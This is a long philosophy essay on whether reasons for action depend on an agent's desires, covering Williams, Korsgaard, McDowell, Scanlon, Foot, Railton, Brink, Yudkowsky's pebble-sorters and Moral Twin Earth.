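Suppose the stamp collector could reason perfectly and still want only stamps. No argument would then persuade him to refuse the stamp, but the prisoner's pain might still be a reason for him to refuse it. Bernard Williams thought it would not be one. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), he distinguished two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason. An internal reason is one the agent could reach by sound deliberation from existing motives. An external reason is one the agent has even if no such deliberation would lead to it. Williams argued that all reasons for action are internal.

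### Gin and petrol

The simplest view of this kind is that people have a reason to do whatever they believe will satisfy one of their desires. Williams thinks this is too simple. He imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is really petrol. Williams finds it more natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. His desire and belief would still explain why he drank it. We should therefore correct a person's false beliefs before deciding what reasons he has.

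People can also have reasons they don't know about. If a woman wants to catch the last train and the railway has made it an hour earlier, she has a reason to leave now, whether or not she knows about the change.

Williams understands motives broadly, to include loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects, and he says that many of these will not be selfish. He also understands deliberation broadly, to include working out how to fit two plans into one day or what would make for an entertaining evening. Imagination can create or destroy desires, as when a man who longs to live on a farm pictures the winter mornings and loses interest. So a person may have an internal reason to do something he currently has no wish to do.

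In Williams's later formulation, a person has a reason to do something only if there is a sound deliberative route from their existing motives to doing it.

A man may need medicine but say he has no interest in his health. We usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well, and if he does, he has an internal reason to take it. But if he really doesn't care, has no false beliefs, and could not come to care by deliberating, Williams concludes that the man has no reason to take the medicine. Williams adds that these are strong assumptions and that we can seldom know they are true.

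### Owen Wingrave joins the army

Williams's argument against external reasons uses a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If the family learned that none of his motives could lead him to enlist, they would still say that there was a reason for him to do it, so they seem to mean an external reason. Williams argues roughly as follows:

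1. If something is a reason to act, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain the action.
2. An external reason holds whatever the agent wants, so the mere fact that Owen has one could not explain his joining the army.
3. His believing that family honour is a reason could explain it, but to come to believe this he would have to acquire a new motive.
4. A rousing speech might give him both the belief and the motive. If the reason is genuine, however, he must be able to reach the belief by considering the matter correctly.
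5. So to say that Owen has an external reason implies that he would want to join if he deliberated correctly, whatever he wanted before.
6. But deliberation has to start from the motives he has. If it could lead from them to joining the army, the reason would be internal after all.

Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that it would be better if Owen joined.

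Philosophers disagree about how Williams's argument works. In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, Stephen Finlay sets out four versions of the usual interpretation, finds weaknesses in each, and suggests that readers have widely misunderstood Williams.

The requirement that reasons explain actions seems to support the argument less than it appears to. Williams would agree that the man with the petrol has a reason to put down his glass, but this reason can't explain anything the man does until he learns what he is holding. A defender of external reasons can similarly say that family honour explains nothing Owen does now, but would explain his enlisting if he came to see it as a reason. The difference is that the man with the petrol needs only to learn a fact, and his existing wish not to poison himself would then move him to put down the glass. The argument therefore depends on the assumption,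 in steps 5 and 6, that people can come to see a reason correctly only by deliberating from motives they already have.

Step 1 may also be false. Julia Markovits, in *Moral Reason* (2014), agrees with Williams that reasons depend on people's motives, but rejects this argument for that view because we sometimes cannot act for the reasons we have. Mark Schroeder gives the example of Nate, who loves successful surprise parties. If his friends are waiting in his living room, he has a reason to go home. But he can't go home for that reason, because knowing about the party would ruin the surprise.

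There are other arguments for Williams's conclusion. *Reasons internalism* (Lord and Plunkett, 2017) describes one from Schroeder about two men whose friends invite them to a party with dancing. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Desires explain this difference, and a theory in which they explained all reasons would be simple. Kate Manne argues from the practice of giving advice. She thinks that if we urge people to do something they would not want to do even after talking it through exhaustively, we have stopped advising them and started browbeating them.

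Both arguments have some force, but they fit some cases better than others. Nobody minds that reasons to go dancing depend on one's tastes. And advising the collector may be pointless if he won't listen, but what we told him could still be true.

### The husband who doesn't care

In a later essay, *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Williams discusses a man who treats his wife badly. We tell him he has a reason to be nicer to her. He asks what it is, and we say that she is his wife. He answers that he doesn't care. We try everything else we can think of and find that nothing in him responds. On Williams's view, this man has no reason to treat her better.

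Williams does not think this makes the man's conduct acceptable. We can still call him cruel, selfish, ungrateful and brutal, and say that it would be better if he changed. But we can't say that he has a reason to change. Williams suspects that people who insist he has one want to accuse him of being irrational. He calls that accusation "bluff" if they have already admitted that the man couldn't reason his way to being kinder.

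Blame is harder for Williams to explain. He notes, in a passage Gardner quotes in *Why Blame?*, that we seem able to blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motive to be concerned about her. If blaming him implies that he had a reason to act differently, that reason seems to be an external one.

Williams answers that most people want the respect of others, or at least of people they respect. When we blame a man, we treat him as if he already had a reason to behave better, and because he wants our respect, this can help give him one. Blame doesn't work on someone who cares about nobody's opinion. Williams thinks we regard such people as hopeless or dangerous rather than as suitable targets for blame.

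This is a plausible account of what blame can achieve. But the man's wife would probably say she blames him because of what he did to her, and she need not expect her blame to improve him.

### What can deliberation do?

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, accepts that reasons must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as those people are rational. A man who wants to recover and knows that a pill will cure him may still not take it because he is depressed or furious with his doctor. He has a reason to take the pill but is failing to respond to that reason.

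Korsgaard distinguishes doubts about whether reason can motivate us from doubts about whether reason alone can determine what we should do. She argues that the first kind of doubt always depends on the second. Williams's condition refers to sound deliberation, so we can't use it to rule anything out until we know what sound deliberation includes.

Even taking the means to one's ends requires more than a desire. A woman who wants bread and knows that the baker sells it has to connect what she wants with what she knows. If she needed a further desire to do that, she would need another to connect that desire with the rest, and so on, much as Achilles had to keep adding premises for the Tortoise. Deliberation therefore involves at least one principle that isn't a desire. If it also involved a principle like Kant's, it would lead every rational agent to morality, whatever they had wanted before.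 Moral reasons would then be internal reasons for everyone. Williams later agreed that Kant's view could count as a limiting case of his own.

Korsgaard seems right that Williams's condition doesn't refute Kant, though it doesn't support him either. Someone still has to show that reasoning includes a principle that would lead the collector to refuse the stamp, and neither Kant nor Korsgaard has done so. If either had, some argument could bring the reason home to every agent who was reasoning properly. Only people whose reasoning had failed, like the man who is furious with his doctor, would fail to recognize it.

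### Markovits's stamp collector

Markovits also tries to reach universal moral reasons from internal ones. She begins with humility. If I say that other people's aims are worthless and that they just can't see it, I am claiming a special insight into what matters. She thinks we should presume that everyone's aims are worthwhile, and give up the presumption only when we can point to a mistake in someone's reasoning. Her argument for morality then goes roughly like this:

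1. If I value something after reasoning well, I have a reason to pursue it.
2. There must be some general explanation of this. It can't just be one brute fact that valuing pomegranates gives me a reason to eat them, and another that valuing a board game gives me a reason to play it.
3. The best explanation is that my aims matter because they matter to me and I matter.
4. Other people matter in the same way.
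5. So their aims give me reasons too.

Someone might say at step 3 that our aims matter because they make us happy. Markovits replies with the example of a physicist who sacrifices his own well-being for knowledge. If his aim is worthwhile, happiness can't be what makes it so.

She also considers a person who cares only about collecting stamps. According to *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* (Sobel, 2016), she allows that his values might be quite systematic but thinks he would lack humility, because he would dismiss most other people's views about what is valuable and have no way to defend doing so.

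Sobel thinks this is a good objection to a collector who believes that stamps matter for everybody and that nothing else does. But a collector can instead say that each person's values give that person reasons. He then treats everyone alike, and he can explain in general terms why his own aims give him reasons. To rule this out, Markovits suggests that I can recognise your reason to help your child only if I think there is some value for everyone in parents' helping their children. Sobel points out that she says only that she suspects this. She therefore hasn't shown that the collector contradicts himself.

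A review of *Moral Reason* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds that a sceptic about morality would reject the presumption that everyone's aims matter equally, because this is already close to the moral principle Markovits wants to prove. The review also questions the appeal to humility, since Markovits agrees that torturing someone for fun is uncontroversially wrong, and insisting on this to the few who deny it hardly seems arrogant.

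Both criticisms seem correct, and they raise a problem for Markovits. She thinks people's reasons depend on their aims, so if her argument doesn't work on the collector, she apparently has to agree with Williams that the collector has no reason to refuse.

### Conversion

John McDowell, in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), rejects the link between reasons and deliberation. He agrees that if Owen has an external reason to enlist, Owen must be able to come to see the matter correctly, but he denies that Owen would have to get there by deliberating, since it might take something more like a conversion.

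For example, a man might hear only scraping in string quartets. No reasoning from his present tastes would make him enjoy them, but after a year of going to concerts with a friend, he may hear what he had been missing. Many people learn to see other people's pain as a reason in a similar way, from parents who taught them before they were old enough to deliberate about it. Someone who missed this upbringing might not be able to make up for it by thinking.

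Williams had already admitted that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion. He concluded only that it is often vague whether someone has an internal reason. If the cruel husband softened after nursing his wife through an illness, we could perhaps say that he had deliberated, in a broad sense, and had an internal reason all along. McDowell doesn't need to decide whether this was deliberation, because he thinks the husband could have had the reason either way.

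People can also be converted to bad values. The Murder, Incorporated employee's upbringing taught him to see a bank manager's life as worth nothing. McDowell can say that a good conversion enables people to see reasons that are really there, while a bad one blinds them to those reasons. But we can use this to tell good conversions from bad ones only if we already know which reasons there are. McDowell has shown that Williams didn't rule out external reasons, but not that they exist.

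Lord and Plunkett describe McDowell as holding, roughly, that a reason must be able to motivate an ideally virtuous version of the agent. Williams objected that virtuous people are a poor guide to the reasons the rest of us have. A man who can't stop after one drink has a reason to avoid the pub that a temperate man doesn't have. McDowell could answer, as Smith did about his own ideal agents, that the drinker's reasons depend on what the virtuous man would want the drinker to do.

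### Reasons that don't depend on us

Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and Enoch go further and hold that a reason can exist whether or not anything could bring the agent to see it. Parfit gives the example of someone who will die young without some medicine and lose many happy years. Even after ideal deliberation, this person has no desire to take it. Parfit thinks the person obviously has a reason to take it, while Williams has to say the person has none.

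Lord and Plunkett mention examples of the opposite kind, in which someone wants to do something but seems to have no reason to, such as a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. They advise caution about both kinds of case. The man might have a very weak reason that we overlook because it would be odd to mention. In Parfit's example, we might be judging only that it would be good if the person took the medicine. We might also be failing to imagine someone who really doesn't care, as Street says we do with her ideally consistent Caligula.

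Reasons for belief give Parfit's side some support. Suppose a man believes that the earth is 6,000 years old, and no reasoning from his present convictions would change his mind. We would normally say that the evidence from rocks still gives him a reason to change it. If reasons for belief don't depend on what a person is already disposed to accept, we can ask why reasons for action should.

Markovits answers that our senses are an uncontroversial source of information about the world, but that we have no comparable source for what is valuable. The review of her book replies that people agree that many things are worth pursuing, even though they don't agree on how we know this. We also rightly believe much of what other people tell us, without an agreed theory of why we should.

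### Is it bluff?

Scanlon responds to Williams in an appendix to *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks we can say that the cruel husband has a reason to change without calling him irrational. Scanlon reserves "irrational" for people who fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be reasons. The husband doesn't judge his wife's misery to be a reason, so Scanlon considers him mistaken but not irrational. Williams later conceded that his opponents don't have to call the husband irrational.

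I think this answers the charge of bluff, at least for people who are content to say that the husband is wrong about his reasons. It does not help Kant, who thought that wrongdoers act against their own reason.

Williams can still ask what we add by saying that the husband has a reason to stop, if we have already called him cruel. Scanlon replies that when we call a man cruel or inconsiderate, we accuse him of failing to be moved by certain considerations. If his wife's misery gives him no reason to stop, it is hard to see why being unmoved by it is a failing.

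Scanlon is right that this is how most of us think about cruelty. But people can also fall short of a standard that gives them no reason to act, as Foot said of etiquette. Williams could say that the husband fails by our standards for husbands, which matter to us and to his wife but not to him. Scanlon's argument will convince people who already think cruelty is a worse kind of failing than bad manners, and that it is worse partly because the husband is missing something he ought to see.

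### Harman and Frankena

Harman had a similar dispute with Frankena over the definition behind Harman's first assumption. On that definition, people have a conclusive reason to do something only if warranted reasoning could lead them to decide to do it.

Frankena had argued in 1958 that "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is something that could move a person to act, while a justifying reason is a reason to think that one ought to act. Defenders of universal morality can then say that Harman's definition covers only motivating reasons. The collector may have a compelling reason to think that he ought to refuse the stamp, even if nothing could move him to do so.

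Harman replies that Frankena has given no evidence of an ambiguity. Frankena's examples show that some reasons are moral and others are selfish, but this doesn't give the word "reason" two meanings, just as "dog" doesn't have two meanings because some dogs are large and others are small. Harman also thinks the definition of a justifying reason is circular. To think you ought to do something is to think you have reasons to do it. If these are justifying reasons, then thinking you ought to refuse the stamp means thinking you have a reason to think you ought to refuse it, which doesn't explain what "ought" means.

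The circularity is a serious problem for Frankena's definition, but later defenders of external reasons don't need that definition. Parfit and Scanlon say that a justifying reason counts in favour of the act itself, not just in favour of a belief about the act. For example, the prisoner's pain counts in favour of leaving him alone. They also don't need to claim that "reason" is ambiguous in the way Frankena thought, because they can say that a motivating reason is whatever the agent took to count in favour of acting.

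However, Scanlon admits that he can't explain "counts in favour of" except by saying that it means being a reason. Harman would probably find this unhelpful, but his own definition mentions *warranted* reasoning, and he would have to say what warrants it. If it is warranted to move directly from "this will hurt him" to "I won't do it", then even on Harman's definition the collector may have a reason to refuse. Harman would deny that this move is warranted, because he thinks that practical reasoning only makes a person's existing beliefs, desires and intentions fit together better. The disagreement is about what good reasoning is, and we can't settle it by how people use the word "reason".

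### Authority without persuasion

If external reasons exist, a requirement can have authority over an agent even if no argument would move them. Harman's first assumption would then be false. Clear-headed killers would be failing to notice a reason they have, as a man without a sense of smell fails to notice a gas leak, so they would not be evidence for relativism.

But external reasons alone wouldn't establish absolutism in Harman's strong sense. Williams points out that external reasons need not be moral. The Wingraves thought family honour gave Owen such a reason, and anyone who believes that the prisoner's pain gives the collector a reason, but that family honour doesn't give Owen one, has to explain the difference. The moral reasons would also have to be strong, because the stamp's rarity might outweigh a slight reason to spare the prisoner.

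### The price of external reasons

Williams's view has the advantage that desires are a familiar part of the world. Psychologists can study them, and we often know our own. If reasons depend on desires, reasons may be no more mysterious than desires are. Defenders of external reasons have to say what else makes it true that the collector should refuse.

Parfit and Scanlon think this demand is partly misguided, because truths about reasons are like truths of arithmetic. There are infinitely many primes, but nobody expects to find them somewhere in space. Scanlon holds that we answer questions about reasons by the standards for thinking about reasons, just as we answer mathematical questions by mathematical standards, and that neither subject needs support from physics. He adds that this doesn't justify belief in witches, because people who believe in witches make claims about causes that conflict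 with science.

This makes external reasons less strange, but a subject can have its own standards without having authority over us. A complete and consistent code of etiquette wouldn't conflict with physics either. Scanlon would say that we can sensibly ask whether we have reason to follow etiquette, but not whether we have reason to do what we have most reason to do. The collector could agree and still deny that pain is one of the reasons.

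Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), accepts that facts about reasons are not part of nature, but argues that we are still entitled to believe in them. Scientists believe in electrons because electrons are part of their best explanations. We can't avoid deliberating about what to do, and when we deliberate we try to discover the right answer instead of picking one. Enoch thinks deliberating this way commits us to there being right answers, and he thinks we are justified in believing in whatever we need for a project we can't avoid.

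His argument resembles the constitutivist arguments he criticises for showing only what agents can't coherently deny. He could reply that he claims only that the belief is justified, not that he has proved it. Even so, the collector deliberates mainly about which stamps to buy, so if deliberating commits the collector to there being right answers, those answers may all be about stamps.

It is also hard to explain how we could know about external reasons. If they cause nothing, they can't affect our brains as light and sound do. Evolution and upbringing have shaped what we care about, and Street argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had led us to care about just those things that, as a matter of independent fact, we should care about. Enoch replies that survival is usually good. Evolution made us value what helped our ancestors survive, so our judgments began somewhere near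 the truth, and we have been able to improve them by reasoning.

Enoch defends our judgments about what is good by using a judgment of the same kind. This is circular, but it need not defeat his argument, since we also use arithmetic to check arithmetic. Unlike bad arithmetic, though, the collector's indifference doesn't lead to false predictions, so it is hard to see how anyone could test whether he or we are right about his reasons.

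Internalists don't escape these problems completely. They have to explain what makes it true that a man who wants to live has a reason to take his medicine, and why some deliberation counts as sound. Lord and Plunkett note that people who explain reasons in terms of rationality can claim to have fitted reasons into nature only if they can fit rationality into it too. Internalists are better placed with the collector, though. He already accepts that he should take the means to his ends, so when they say he has overlooked a reason, they can show him the mistake.

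## Can morality apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to obey?

An absolutist who finds external reasons too mysterious can still say that it would be wrong for a man to torture the prisoner, even if he has no reason to care. Foot argued in 1972 that morality can apply to people who have no reason to obey it, and later philosophers tried to explain what could make this true.

### What does it mean to say that we have to be moral?

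Foot's examples of etiquette and club rules show that a rule can apply to us regardless of what we want and still have no authority over us. Anyone who thinks moral rules have authority therefore has to identify something else that morality has and etiquette lacks.

People often say that we *have to* do what morality requires. Foot considers several things this might mean. A man has to go along if strong men are dragging him, but then we don't judge him morally for going. Someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed because he will suffer if he gets up, but people who say that we have to be honest don't mean that liars always suffer. A nurse has to make her rounds at a certain time, but only while she accepts her job. Foot finds no other sense that fits, and suggests that the words may express no thought at all, only a feeling left by strict moral teaching. Someone can feel as if he is falling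 when he isn't moving, and we don't invent a special sense of "falling" to make his feeling true.

This doesn't prove that there is no further sense. Scanlon would say that we have to do something when we have decisive reason to do it, regardless of what we want. But Foot is right that the strength of the feeling is no evidence for this.

Many people thought Foot's view would destroy morality, since they believed a good person does the right thing because it is right. Foot answers that a charitable man gives because he wants other people to be well, not from an ulterior motive such as winning praise. An honest woman might likewise tell the truth because she wants to live openly with her neighbours. Foot thinks Kant overlooked such people because he believed that everyone who doesn't act from duty is seeking pleasure or happiness.

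A charitable man might stop caring, however. Foot thinks we can still tell him that he ought to care, since the moral "ought" applies to him as before, but she denies that this gives him a reason to. She compares us with the people of Leningrad during the German siege, who had only their fellow citizens' devotion between them and the Germans. That devotion might have failed, but the possibility doesn't seem to have troubled them. Foot suggests that we might have less reason to fear people abandoning morality if we thought of ourselves as "volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice".

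Foot's comparison with the volunteers at Leningrad is attractive, but the city also had police, who arrested people for stealing ration cards. *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020) asks whether such a contingent system could deserve to be called a morality, and how serious the drawbacks of Foot's proposal would be. The prisoner would get little comfort from knowing that the collector never volunteered. Foot could reply that telling the collector about his duty wouldn't make the prisoner any safer.

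### McDowell's reply

McDowell argued against Foot's view that moral reasons depend on desires in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978). Bakhurst illustrates McDowell's position in *Categorical Moral Requirements* with Harry, who is about to dismiss an employee, Anthony. Sukaina tells Harry how much harm this will do. Perhaps he had forgotten that Anthony has dependants, or hadn't thought about how hard it would be for him to find another job. If Harry comes to see the harm as a decisive reason to keep Anthony on, he will want to keep him because he sees that reason, so the reason can't depend on his wanting to.

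On this view, a callous person fails to see some fact that a kind person sees, so they differ in more than what they want. McDowell also held that serious moral reasons "silence" other considerations instead of outweighing them. If a judge knows that the accused is innocent, the convenience of convicting her is no reason at all to do so. Bakhurst adds that a virtuous person can understand the attractions of adultery without thinking that they are any reason to commit it. He also notes that not every moral reason silences other considerations, since people sometimes have good enough non-moral reasons to tell a trivial lie.

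McDowell seems right that we don't have to cite a prior desire to explain every kind act. His claim that callous people always fail to see something is harder to believe. A torturer may understand exactly how frightened his victim is and use that fear. McDowell has to say that the torturer doesn't fully understand the fear, but the only thing the torturer obviously fails to understand is that it gives him a reason to stop.

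McDowell also agreed with Foot that someone can miss a moral reason without being irrational, so his reply wouldn't help us persuade the collector. It explains how the prisoner's pain could move someone who already sees it as a reason, whatever else that person wants. The pain would be a reason for the collector too only if it were an external reason.

D. Z. Phillips raised a different objection to Foot. As Bakhurst explains, Phillips pointed out that a member who is tired of a club's rules can resign, but nobody can resign from morality. Foot can accept this, because it shows only that moral rules never stop applying. If a club refused all resignations, its rules would apply to every member for life, but a member who hated the club might still have no reason to follow them.

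### Foot changes her mind

Foot later rejected her comparison of morality with etiquette, as Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (2021) notes. In a passage from *Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?*, quoted in the Philosophy Forum thread *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she explained that she had taken for granted that reasons had to be based on desires. She now agreed with critics who accused her of "reintroducing subjectivity at the level of rationality" while she insisted that right and wrong were objective.

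In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that we judge living things by what their kind needs. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, and so is an oak with weak roots. Human beings need to rely on one another, so a man who sees no reason to keep his promises or spare a prisoner is defective too, in his practical reasoning. On this view, the collector has a reason to refuse the stamp even though nothing he wants would lead him to.

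Foot's later view would give morality authority over all human beings, but not clearly over anyone else. A rational Martian from a solitary species might not need promises, so breaking one might not be a defect in it. It is also unclear why the needs of a species should give each member a reason to serve them, since an idle wolf may still eat very well. People who are unconvinced by this view can still accept Foot's earlier one, even though she gave it up.

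### Facts about right and wrong

Foot's 1972 paper leaves open what makes it true that the collector would act wrongly. Etiquette holds only because people have adopted it, and if the same were true of morality, a society that had adopted different rules would have a different morality. Peter Railton and David Brink wanted moral facts that belong to the ordinary natural world but don't depend on which rules anyone has adopted.

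Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) starts with what is good for a single person. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew everything about his body and his situation, he would want his ignorant self to drink clear fluids instead. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and what he wants, whether or not he ever learns those facts.

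Railton then extends the idea from one person to everybody. Roughly, an act is right if fully informed people would approve of it when they counted the interests of everyone affected equally. The prisoner has a very strong interest in not being in agony, while the collector wants a stamp and the spectators want some fun. Counted equally, these interests tell against torture, so torturing the prisoner would be wrong. (A large enough crowd of spectators might change the result, which is a familiar objection to adding up interests in this way.)

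The collector's interests count in this calculation, but they don't decide it. His not caring about the prisoner doesn't make the torture right, just as it doesn't stop the prisoner's pain. But Railton thinks that what is rational for a person to do depends on that person's own ends. He says it might be true that someone ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve none of that person's existing ends or interests.

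Smith also appealed to what better-informed people would want, but he made an agent's reasons depend on it, so he needed all rational agents to agree. Railton doesn't need this agreement because he makes wrongness depend on everyone's interests together. The collector's fully informed self could still want only stamps, and torture would still be wrong.

Railton also thought that moral facts could help explain history. A society that ignores the interests of some of its members gives them a motive to resist, so it may come under pressure to treat them better. The pressure can't be very reliable, since slavery lasted for thousands of years. But if there is such pressure, injustice has effects that we can study, which makes it easier to see how people could learn about it.

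Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), held that natural facts constitute moral facts, much as particles constitute a table. "Wrong" doesn't have to mean the same as any scientific description, just as "table" doesn't mean "such and such particles". He also insisted that we take the amoralist seriously. R. M. Hare had suggested that someone who calls an act wrong and doesn't care is using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean only what other people call wrong. Brink replied that an amoralist can agree that an act really is wrong and then ask why he should care. Insisting that he can't mean what he says doesn't answer his question.

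The collector can now be an amoralist who has no false beliefs and makes no bad inferences. He knows how much the prisoner will suffer, and that anyone who counted everyone's interests equally would forbid the torture. He concludes that the torture would be wrong, meaning by "wrong" what we mean, and accepts the stamp anyway. The judgment that he acts wrongly would still be true, for the same sort of reason that smoking is bad for the lungs of a man who doesn't care about them.

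Railton and Brink don't think most people are like this. Most of us have some sympathy for others and do better if others can trust us, so we usually have reasons to be moral. The bored prison guard has plenty of these reasons, but they come from facts about the guard, and we couldn't give them to the collector by proving to him that torture is wrong.

The collector might ask why the impartial standard is the moral one. He could invent a standard that counted only stamps, and there would be facts about what it required too. Railton can answer that people have used words such as "right" and "wrong" to judge conduct from a point of view that isn't just their own, and that the impartial standard fits this use well. That seems a good answer to a question about the word "moral", but it gives the collector no reason to prefer the impartial standard to his own, and Railton doesn't claim that it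 does.

### Pebbles

Yudkowsky arrived at a similar view by asking what the word "right" refers to. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he argues that it names a fixed, complicated standard that includes life, happiness, fairness, freedom and much else. The standard also includes the ways we would revise our judgments if we knew more and thought harder, so people can be wrong about what is right. Human beings care about this standard because of how they evolved and grew up, but its definition doesn't refer to human beings or what they care about.

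Suppose a village adopts the length of its king's foot on his coronation day as a unit of measurement called the foot. If the king's foot swells a year later, that doesn't change anyone's height in feet, because the villagers used the king only to pick out a length, and the word now stands for that length. If his feet had been bigger, they would have used the word "foot" for a greater length, but the church tower would have been just as tall. Saul Kripke called words that keep their reference in this way rigid designators.

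Yudkowsky thinks "right" is like "foot". If a drug in the water supply made us all enjoy cruelty, we might start using the word "right" for cruel acts. But when we ask now whether cruelty would be right in that situation, we are asking about the standard "right" refers to now, and by that standard cruelty would be just as wrong.

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky imagines a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members can usually tell whether a small heap is correct, but they can't say what makes it so. He leaves readers to notice that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. A great leader proclaimed that a heap of 91 was correct, and his followers built many more. Centuries later, the pebble-sorters realised that 91, which is 7 times 13, was incorrect, and they scattered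 all those heaps.

The pebble-sorters argue, make discoveries and correct their ancestors. They also expect any sufficiently clever machine to build correct heaps, because their cleverer machines have so far built better ones. They are wrong, because a very clever machine would know which heaps have a prime number of pebbles but wouldn't have to care. Yudkowsky argues that we would make the same mistake if we expected every intelligent machine to care about what is right.

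If a pebble-sorter met us, it could learn what "right" means, just as we can learn which heaps it calls correct. It could work out that torturing a prisoner for thirteen pebbles would be wrong, and torture him anyway to complete its heap. We would both know that the torture is wrong and that thirteen is prime, so we wouldn't disagree about the torture or the heap.

Humans who differ in their basic values are a harder case for Yudkowsky. He thinks humans share most of their psychology, so they are usually talking about the same thing when they argue about what is right. But if Harman's contented killer would still despise outsiders after learning more and thinking harder, he may mean something different by "right" than we do. On Yudkowsky's account, all humans share a morality only if their underlying psychology is similar enough, and Harman doubted that it is.

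### Is this relativism under another name?

A critic might say that Yudkowsky has only hidden the relativism. If "right" names the standard we care about, the pebble-sorters' corresponding word names the standard they care about. Each species says true things in its own vocabulary, and nothing outside both makes ours the real morality.

Ordinary relativists sometimes appeal to hidden relativity too. In *Relativism*, Kagan says that on their view, moral terms work like "left" and "right", which seem to describe absolute directions until we notice that they depend on where someone is standing. "Slavery is permissible" then means that it is permissible for members of a particular society. Kagan points out two odd results. A society can't be mistaken about its own basic principles, because whatever it accepts is correct for its members. Two societies also can't really disagree, because each is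 talking about its own members. If a reformer tells a slave-owning society that slavery is wrong, her claim is false unless the society's code already condemns slavery or she changes enough minds to change the code.

Yudkowsky avoids the first result, because in his view the pebble-sorters were wrong about 91 even when all of them accepted it, and a human society can be wrong about slavery. He also doesn't restrict moral claims to the speaker's own group. If torture is wrong, it is wrong when pebble-sorters do it and when humans do it to pebble-sorters. This isn't relativism by Harman's definition, since everyone who is subject to any moral demands is subject to the same ones.

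The second result is more of a problem. If two species use their words for different standards, they can't contradict each other by using those words. This is easy to accept about the pebble-sorters, because a translator would write "prime" wherever they said "correct". But they are a convenient example for Yudkowsky, since their word has so little to do with how they treat one another. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons invented an example that is harder for his view.

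### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons first published their example in the early 1990s, as an objection to realists such as Richard Boyd. Boyd held that a moral word refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of it, much as "water" refers to the stuff in rivers and taps that led people to use the word. Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the rivers contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. He concluded that people there mean XYZ when they say "water". A visitor from Earth might at first argue with them about whether water is H₂O, but the argument would end once a chemist explained the difference.

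Moral Twin Earth is also very like Earth. People there use the word "right" as we do, to decide how to act, to praise and blame people, and to bring up their children, and they usually try to do what they call right. But different properties regulate their use of the word. In the thought experiment, we on Earth call acts right roughly when they have the best consequences, even if we haven't all noticed this, while people on Moral Twin Earth call acts right when they conform to certain duties, whatever the consequences. Horgan and Timmons suggest that people there might feel guilt more readily than we do, and sympathy less readily.

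Suppose doctors from both planets run a hospital together. They could kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, and nobody would ever find out. The Earth doctor says this would be right, and the Twin doctor says it wouldn't. If each doctor's word "right" refers to whatever regulates its use, the Earth doctor means that killing the patient would have the best consequences, and the Twin doctor means that it would violate a duty. Both may be correct. Once a linguist explained this to them, they ought to stop arguing, as the people who argued about water did.

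But they wouldn't stop, because the patient is still on the table and each doctor still thinks the other is about to make a terrible mistake. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the doctors mean the same thing by "right" and disagree about what is right. If so, what regulates the use of a moral word can't fix its meaning.

The example also threatens Yudkowsky's account if, as seems likely, the two peoples would keep caring about different standards no matter how long they thought. His story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) comes closer to this example. It describes an alien species that eats most of its own young and considers this supremely virtuous. These aliens admire and blame one another. When we tell them to stop, it seems less natural to say that we are only using a different word.

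### What are the doctors disagreeing about?

Yudkowsky could say that the doctors disagree about what to do. Two people can agree on every fact and still be in conflict. Kant mentions a joke that King Francis I and Emperor Charles V were in perfect harmony because both wanted Milan. One doctor wants to operate and the other wants to prevent it, which is enough to keep them arguing after the linguist has left.

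This explains the conflict, but it leaves out that the Twin doctor thinks the Earth doctor is mistaken and offers her reasons to change her mind. Francis, by contrast, didn't think Charles was mistaken to want Milan. If the doctors were only struggling over what happened to the patient, bribing the Earth doctor or locking her up would make as much sense as reasoning with her.

The doctors might instead be arguing about which standard should have the role that both planets give to the word "right". Similarly, people who argue about whether a racehorse is an athlete may know all the facts about the horse but disagree about how to use the word "athlete". They care because athletes get a kind of respect that animals usually don't. The doctors' disagreement would be real, and they could give reasons for their positions, but it wouldn't be about what is right in either doctor's sense. We can also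 ask whose sense of "should" they are using when they ask which standard *should* have that role.

Brink's reply allows the doctors to contradict each other. He suggests that people use moral words intending to pick out whatever would justify their conduct to one another. The Twins plausibly have this intention too, since they blame and excuse each other as we do. If so, both peoples may be referring to the same property, and at least one of them has misidentified it. But the reply works only if there is a single property for both words to pick out. There might be two if the Twins could justify their conduct to one another by duties and we could justify ours by consequences.

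Some philosophers think we shouldn't trust our reactions to the story. Janice Dowell argues that speakers' knowledge of what words mean in their own language gives them no special insight into a language nobody has ever spoken. When the word is spelled "right" and parents use it to scold their children, it is hard not to hear it as our own word. The warning is fair, but we react the same way to real languages. When missionaries and anthropologists found a foreign word that people used to guide and criticise conduct, they generally translated it as "right" or "good", even if those people approved of very different things.

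The example therefore seems to count against the claim that the standard people happen to care about fixes everything they mean by "right". It doesn't show that there are no moral facts, or that moral facts give everyone a reason to obey. An absolutist could say that both doctors are talking about the same thing and one of them is wrong, and still accept Foot's view that the mistaken doctor might have no reason to care.

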